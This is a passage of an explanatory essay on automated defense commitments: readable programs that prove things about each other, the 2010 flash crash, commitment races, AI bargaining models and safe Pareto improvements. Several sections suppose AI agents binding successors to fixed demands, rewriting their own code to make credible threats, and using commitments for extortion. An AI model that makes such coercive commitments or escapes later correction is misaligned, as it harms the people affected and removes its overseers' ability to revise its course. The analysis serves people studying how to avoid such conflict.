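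Readable programs that reason about each other settle on one outcome even when two are consistent, since each has to return some answer, but that answer can be surprising. Critch and colleagues study a program that defends its ally if it can prove the statement "if I defend, my ally will too." Two copies of this program defend each other, by the same theorem that makes two DupocBots do so, even though they might seem likely to wait for each other in vain.

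The theorem holds whatever the two actions are called, so it also applies to adversaries deciding whether to attack. Suppose each runs the program "hold fire unless I can prove that the other will attack." This is CupodBot with the actions renamed, so if the proof searches are long enough, both programs find the proof and attack. If each instead runs "attack unless I can prove that the other will hold fire," which is DupocBot with the actions renamed, both hold fire. A government choosing between these policies by how peaceful they sound would probably choose the first, which leads to war.

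Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DupocBot would exploit CupodBot. One program's code becomes the other's if "defend" and "desert" change places, so it seems that they must do opposite things. But the proof checker inside the programs might not treat the two words alike. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system that does, and the rest of their argument is short:

1. Exchanging "defend" and "desert" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
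2. Whenever one program's search succeeds, the matching search by its mirror image therefore succeeds too, so DupocBot and CupodBot take opposite actions against each other.
3. DupocBot never defends a program that deserts it.
4. The only remaining possibility is that CupodBot defends and DupocBot deserts.

This holds for any length of search. Under the defense pact's payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. An ally that gives its partner the benefit of the doubt can therefore lose even to a partner whose program is merely cautious.

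Experts can also get apparently easy cases wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program that deserts if it can prove "if I defend, my partner will desert." In an exercise marked easy, they stated that it would defend a partner that always defends. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a long enough search, it deserts everyone, so an ally that added this clause to avoid exploitation would not be committed to defending anyone. The statement the program tries to prove is automatically true if the program won't defend. A proof that it will desert would therefore make it desert, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

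Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairings of 12 such programs, including each program paired with itself. The other nine outcomes are still unknown because they depend on the open question about proof length. These programs are a few lines long and interact with only one other program at a time, so a network of realistic defense programs would be much harder to predict.

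### Minutes and seconds in the 2010 flash crash

Critch and colleagues mention the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a case in which automated decisions surprised their designers. Staff of the two American market regulators investigated the crash, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the release of their final findings to that September.

The regulators traced the crash to an investor that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, as protection against falling prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's program fed in orders at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When other programs reacted to these sales by trading more, volume rose, so the investor's program sold faster.

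According to the official timings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In total, investors reducing their holdings, including the one running the program, sold about 80,000 contracts, while investors on the other side bought about 50,000. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic brake stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The program kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51.

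CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disputed the emphasis on one seller, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the orders were executing. But if CME is right that the order was ordinary, the market was vulnerable to a small disturbance, which is more worrying for a network of promises than one reckless program would be.

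The five-second pause is the most encouraging detail because it worked without anyone having to understand the crash first. But it worked partly because some buyers thought the price was too low and needed only a moment to act. A war has no such buyers, and nobody can cancel a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade. The pause also covered only one market, and a second crisis, in individual shares, was beginning at about the same time.

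### Brakes and what they cost

A delay before each promise takes effect would give people time to discover errors. If a day's wait exposed nine in ten false alarms, the yearly risk in the network of 20 would fall from 18 percent to about 2 percent. But the adversary might win within that day. If the chance of that is one in three, help arrives in time with probability 0.67, which still deters the adversary in the opening example. If the chance is 70 percent, the probability of timely help drops to 0.3, and the adversary attacks.

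Swaps have a similar problem. Schuldenzucker and colleagues discuss a model in which swaps pay one round after a default. In that model, a solution always exists, but an insured bank may go bankrupt while it waits for payment.

A cap on the total response would limit the size of a war directly. But a cap of two defenders would not deter the adversary that values a province at 150, since deterring it takes a third. A cap also adds a hidden "unless" clause to each promise, since each ally fights unless enough others already are, and each would prefer the others to fill the quota. The allies could avoid a dispute over who fights by fixing the order in advance, but the adversary would then know whose forces to disable first.

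Promises could also exclude wars that an ally entered because of a separate promise. If a guarantor went to war for its protégé, its other allies would have no duty to follow, so the chain reaction would stop with the guarantor. But the guarantor would lose its own protection when it helped someone else, which would make it less willing to promise help at all. An adversary could also attack the protégé to draw the guarantor into a war without its allies.

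Human confirmation is the most familiar safeguard against chain reactions, but it may also damage credibility the most because, like an override, it lets a reluctant guarantor stay out. Outside reviewers who judged only whether the alarm was real would reduce this problem, but the time they took to decide would delay the response.

The allies could make the first guarantor's help automatic and require confirmation only from parties further along the chain. An adversary that one guarantor can deter would still face certain opposition. If later parties approved 40 percent of the time and k were 2, a war would involve about five defenders on average, counting the first guarantor, instead of the whole network. This would weaken deterrence against an adversary strong enough to defeat the first guarantor alone, which may be the adversary the larger alliance was meant to stop.

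## Who sets the terms, and who commits first

A program that carries out a defense promise has to contain definite terms, and the parties will want different ones. The protégé wants broad cover, with a low threshold for triggering it and the benefit of the doubt about who started the war, while the guarantor wants narrow cover. They have to settle this disagreement before they sign, whereas a vague treaty would let them put it off, as the members of the Triple Alliance did when each kept the right to judge provocation for itself.

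Prospective allies may fail to agree on terms. *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021) discusses Paul Poast's book *Arguing About Alliances*, which compares failed and successful alliance negotiations. Poast finds that talks usually succeed when the parties have similar war plans, and are likely to fail when the plans differ and the parties have attractive alternatives. Tongfi Kim, one of the reviewers, adds that a desperate party will propose something close to what the other side already wants, and that states have reason to hide any wish to entrap their allies. Inspecting a protégé's code wouldn't reveal such a wish if a minister held it but it wasn't written into the code.

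Programs that can read each other may deadlock too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The same payoffs could describe an alliance. Suppose a broad treaty is worth 3 to the protégé and 1 to the guarantor, a narrow one is worth 1 to the protégé and 3 to the guarantor, and no treaty is worth nothing to either. The protégé thinks the guarantor has probably submitted a program that accepts the broad treaty if the protégé's program always insists on it, and otherwise insists on the narrow one. The protégé's best reply is then a program that always insists on the broad treaty. If the guarantor reasons the same way, it submits a program that always insists on the narrow treaty, and they reach no agreement.

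### An adversary that binds itself

The adversary can also use a binding device. Suppose it wants one province. As before, it gains 40 if nobody resists and loses 60 if the guarantor fights, while the guarantor loses 50 by fighting and 20 by letting the adversary take the province. The guarantor can bind itself to a broad promise, which covers all of the protégé's territory, or to a narrow one, which leaves out the province. Either promise lowers the guarantor's payoff by a further 1.

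If the guarantor makes the broad promise first, the adversary does not invade. But suppose the adversary commits first, by showing the guarantor the code of a program that orders an invasion of the province whatever the guarantor promises. A broad promise can no longer deter the invasion, so it would only commit the guarantor to a war. The guarantor does better to make the narrow promise and let the province fall.

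| Who binds first | Result | Guarantor | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, to the broad promise | Peace | −1 | 0 |
| Adversary, to invade | Narrow promise, and the province falls | −21 | 40 |
| Both, before seeing each other's programs | War | −51 | −60 |

In the second row, the adversary gains 40, the same as if nobody could bind themselves. For this province, the guarantor's device is worth having only if the guarantor uses it first.

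The adversary is taking a gamble, because the guarantor may already have made the broad promise. Let v be the chance that the guarantor sees the adversary's program in time to back down. Binding itself then gives the adversary

40v − 60(1 − v) = 100v − 60,

which is positive if v is above 0.6. The guarantor has to guess too. If r is the chance that the adversary has already bound itself, the broad promise loses the guarantor 1 + 50r on average and the narrow one loses it 21, so the broad promise is better if r is below 0.4.

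Suppose the adversary puts v at 0.7 and the guarantor puts r at 0.3. Each binds itself, which is sensible by its own estimate, and they go to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar accident in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and because verification takes time, neither learns of the other's demand until both are fixed.

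An adversary can also make its attack conditional on the promise. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) begins with the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. In the paper's hypothetical, spies learn that an enemy has ordered a strike if the letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then provoke the attack it was meant to deter, but forbidding it would leave Britain defenseless.

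### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will compete to bind themselves early. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore control the others. Who is first depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, because an agent that has already learned of a commitment can only adapt to it. This pushes agents to commit before they have thought carefully.

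The power to bind oneself can be used for extortion as well as defense. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Normally the threat is empty, so the owner keeps the coin. But if the second player can bind itself in advance to start the war unless it gets the coin, the owner hands it over. Binding oneself makes a defense promise believable in the same way. Leskelä similarly expects, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, that credible commitments will both stabilize agreements and make threats more efficient.

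Even agents that commit only to resisting bullying might end up at war, because they might define bullying differently. Kokotajlo mentions two standard ideas of a fair division, and they can differ widely. Suppose two agents are dividing something worth 100, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first has sworn to fight for 67 and the second for 50, their demands add up to 117, more than there is to divide.

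One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that people lack the means to make devastating commitments, whereas an AI could make one by altering its own code and might worry less about its reputation. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem. A guarantor with many allies has more reason than most to worry about its reputation, because giving way once may invite the next demand. That also gives it a reason to bind itself early.

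### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining

The worked case gave each side one chance to bind itself. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, allows for a longer contest between two agents:

1. At any time, an agent can bind itself to limits on the program it will eventually use. These commitments can be partial. A guarantor might promise never to give up the protégé's capital but leave the province open, or it might hand later decisions to a successor with known values.
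2. It can open or close the channels through which it learns what the other agent has committed to.
3. It can prepare, by thinking or by developing better ways to commit.
4. At a moment called T, both agents know the single program that each has chosen.
5. The programs then state their demands and what they will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents settle. If not, each carries out its fallback, which may be war.

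An agent can defend itself by closing a channel. In the worked case, a guarantor that can't receive news of the adversary's program can't back down because of it, so v is 0. If the adversary knows this and expects the broad promise, it would only lose 60 by binding itself. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might close its channels until it can commit to the program it really wants. But the other agent may be doing the same, and then neither can see that they are about to collide.

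The model leaves out private information and commitments that are only partly credible, though DiGiovanni doesn't expect either to change which remedies look most promising. The model also covers only two agents, which matters more here because a defense promise involves at least three parties and its guarantor usually has a reputation to protect.

Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume this, and DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why, using two agents called Alice and Bob. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice can foresee this and add a clause that demands more if Bob has read it. Bob could instead choose without looking, using a program that lowers its demands if they turn out to be incompatible with hers, but Alice can add a clause that demands more in that case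 too. Since trying to avoid conflict may get him a worse deal, Bob may prefer to commit without reading her program. He then may not know enough to choose his best reply to it, so the two programs may not form an equilibrium.

Bob might be able to predict Alice's program from her past behavior. DiGiovanni answers that her past decisions may have involved much lower stakes, and that her beliefs have probably changed since then. This reply is stronger for a war between major powers, which has few close precedents, than for agents that bargain every day. Alice's clause also works only if she can tell whether Bob looked at her program. If she can, deterrence has another problem, because a guarantor needs the adversary to read its promise, and the adversary may do better by refusing.

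### Which games commitments can't change

Landis and Schwartzbach study games whose equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make irrevocable conditional commitments, whatever order they commit in. They call these games Stackelberg resilient. A game is resilient, for instance, if it already has an equilibrium that is every player's favorite outcome. Unlike DiGiovanni, they assume that players see earlier commitments and correctly work out what will follow.

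Small details of a contract can decide whether it is resilient. For example, two contracts both hold a buyer's payment until a seller delivers, but handle disputes differently. In one, a buyer who wrongly disputes a delivery loses a deposit. A spiteful seller can commit to withholding the item unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery, and at some prices the buyer does best to comply and lose the deposit. The other contract sends contested disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. It is resilient, partly because the judge might side with the buyer in a false dispute.

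Checking whether a game is resilient is easy when there are two players who can see every move, but it is NP-hard in general with three or more, so allies may be unable to tell whether their terms are open to extortion. A game that is resilient when a certain number of players can bind themselves is also resilient when fewer can.

One of their examples has three players, who could be read as an adversary, a protégé and a guarantor. The adversary threatens a move that would hurt the protégé unless the protégé commits to giving way. The threat works because everyone can predict how the guarantor would respond to that move. If the guarantor commits before the adversary, it can promise a different response that makes resisting better for the protégé than giving way, at some loss to itself. The adversary then has no useful threat. If the guarantor commits last, it can't help, because the others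 know it will do whatever suits it by then.

A guarantor needs a situation in which its own commitment works and the adversary's doesn't, and in this example that depends on committing first. A resilient game doesn't meet this need, because no commitment can change it and so a defense promise achieves nothing.

### Refusing to reward threats

A guarantor could bind itself to a policy instead of a fixed promise, such as covering the province even if the adversary has bound itself to invade. An adversary that knows this in advance gains nothing by binding itself. But an adversary that didn't know about the policy, or didn't believe it, may already be bound, and then war follows. In the worked case, the policy beats the narrow promise only if it has a more than 60 percent chance of stopping the adversary from binding itself. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a threat,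 and the adversary might count the guarantor's broad promise as one.

A program could also adjust its demands to the program it meets. DiGiovanni describes one that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. It takes everything from a soft opponent but fights one that insists on 60 percent. A program that gave way to stubborn opponents would avoid that fight but reward stubbornness. How well a responsive program does therefore depends on which programs the others have submitted, and nobody knows that when choosing.

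### Agreeing on something better than war

Another approach keeps each party's demands the same but changes what happens when they conflict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for games in which players change the instructions they give to their representatives.

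DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from renegotiation programs:

```
RenegotiationBot(other):
    if other is also a renegotiation program:
        work out what our two default programs would do
        if we both propose the same improvement on that result:
            do my part of the improvement
        else:
            do what my default program would do
    else:
        run my default program against other
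```

The clause doesn't make the default program concede more. The improvement replaces only the result that the two defaults would have produced anyway, so an opponent that raises its demands because it has seen the clause doesn't qualify for the improvement. Adding the clause therefore can't hurt a player, as long as nobody punishes players for having it.

The parties still have to propose the same improvement, which could restart the original quarrel. DiGiovanni and colleagues have each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's program. The two then pick an efficient outcome, one that wastes nothing, from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players then have no reason to refuse terms that guarantee each at least its worst efficient outcome. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*,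 give the example of two nations that dispute a territory worth 100 and would each lose 50 in a war. Each nation's worst efficient outcome is to concede the whole territory and get 0, so neither ends up with less than 0.

The proof assumes that the parties commit independently, that every commitment is fully credible, that everyone knows the payoffs, and that nobody expects punishment for being open to renegotiation. Whether it would hold if one side committed first is still unknown, which is a serious gap for a guarantor facing an adversary that has already committed.

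These clauses also create a moral hazard of their own. In the worked case, suppose the guarantor and the adversary agree that if their commitments clash, they will toss a coin for the province instead of fighting. A clash is now worth 20 to the adversary on average instead of −60, so binding itself gives it

40v + 20(1 − v),

which is positive for any v. The broad promise now loses the guarantor only 1 + 10r, which is always less than 21. So both always bind themselves, and the adversary wins the province half the time. A guarantor that moved first without the clause would have kept it safe for 1. The coin toss is also a deal over the protégé's land, and a protégé left out of the negotiations could fairly call it abandonment.

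The Center on Long-Term Risk recognizes the problem of higher demands. One condition it is studying would require each party to demand only what it would have demanded if the other had refused to renegotiate. An adversary that put v at 0.5 would then have to limit its demand. This is hard to check because the code shows a party's default program but not whether the party would have chosen that default without the clause.

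States might find it easier to use promises that others can check afterwards. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) imagine two countries disputing a sea route opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If both make announcements, they share control of the route, which is worth 2 to each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and lose 10 each. Each could also claim the other country's waters, but that is always a worse choice, so neither does.

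The countries agree to write their choices on paper and reveal them together. They have bound themselves to act on the result, using a lottery that turns each original payoff x into 0.6x + 2. Joint control rises from 2 to 3.2, the loser's payoff rises from 0 to 2, and the winner still gets 5. By this formula, the payoff from fighting rises from −10 to −4, which a fair coin flip between war and joint control would produce, although the paper's table gives −5.5. Every result is at least as good as before for both countries, so they don't need to agree on who would have won.

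This assumes that governments ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is fine for an agent that maximizes expected payoffs, but a cabinet might be more willing to choose the navy if it knew that half of the resulting wars would never happen.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. In randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements possible far more often, but they also made it harder to agree on which one to use. The players can also sell an outsider the right to be paid if they clash. They then pay the outsider instead of fighting. This leaves them as badly off as a war would have, but the outsider receives what they lose, whereas a war would have destroyed it. The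 players gain the price the outsider paid for that right. This would suit companies better than states, because it requires money to make up for whatever war would have done.

### Changing the terms later

Terms that suited both allies when they signed may not suit them later. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 bilateral alliances signed from 1816 to 1989. Of these, 34 percent ended because a member violated the terms, 16 percent ended because they had served their purpose, and 25 percent ended because the allies agreed to replace the treaty with a new one. A device that prevented every change would have stopped those replacements as well as the violations.

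A promise that nobody can change could become dangerous. Suppose its trigger misclassifies 20 percent of provoked wars as unprovoked. If the protégé values the prize at 70, it expects to lose 10 by provoking a war, so it holds back. Years later, a new government values the prize at 270 and expects to gain 30 from the same provocation, but the guarantor can't withdraw.

If the allies can change the promise by mutual consent, the protégé can refuse, but the guarantor and the adversary could buy its consent once an attack has begun. Releasing the guarantor from the war would leave the guarantor 30 better off and the adversary 100 better off. If the protégé would accept 50, the guarantor and the adversary could pay it 25 each. The guarantor would then lose 45 instead of 50, and the adversary would gain 15 instead of losing 60. An adversary that expects such a deal will attack, so the right to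 renegotiate brings back the time inconsistency that binding was supposed to remove. Deterrence survives only if the adversary expects its own share of the price to be at least 40.

The allies could allow changes only in peacetime. The guarantor might still press the protégé to accept weaker terms, for example by threatening to withhold other aid, but the protégé would at least have time to prepare, as it would if repeal required notice. A fixed term is simpler, and Leeds and Savun found that alliances with one are easier to renegotiate. But the adversary would also know the expiry date, and could bind itself in advance to invade the day after, unless the allies had agreed on a new promise that took effect before the old one ran out.
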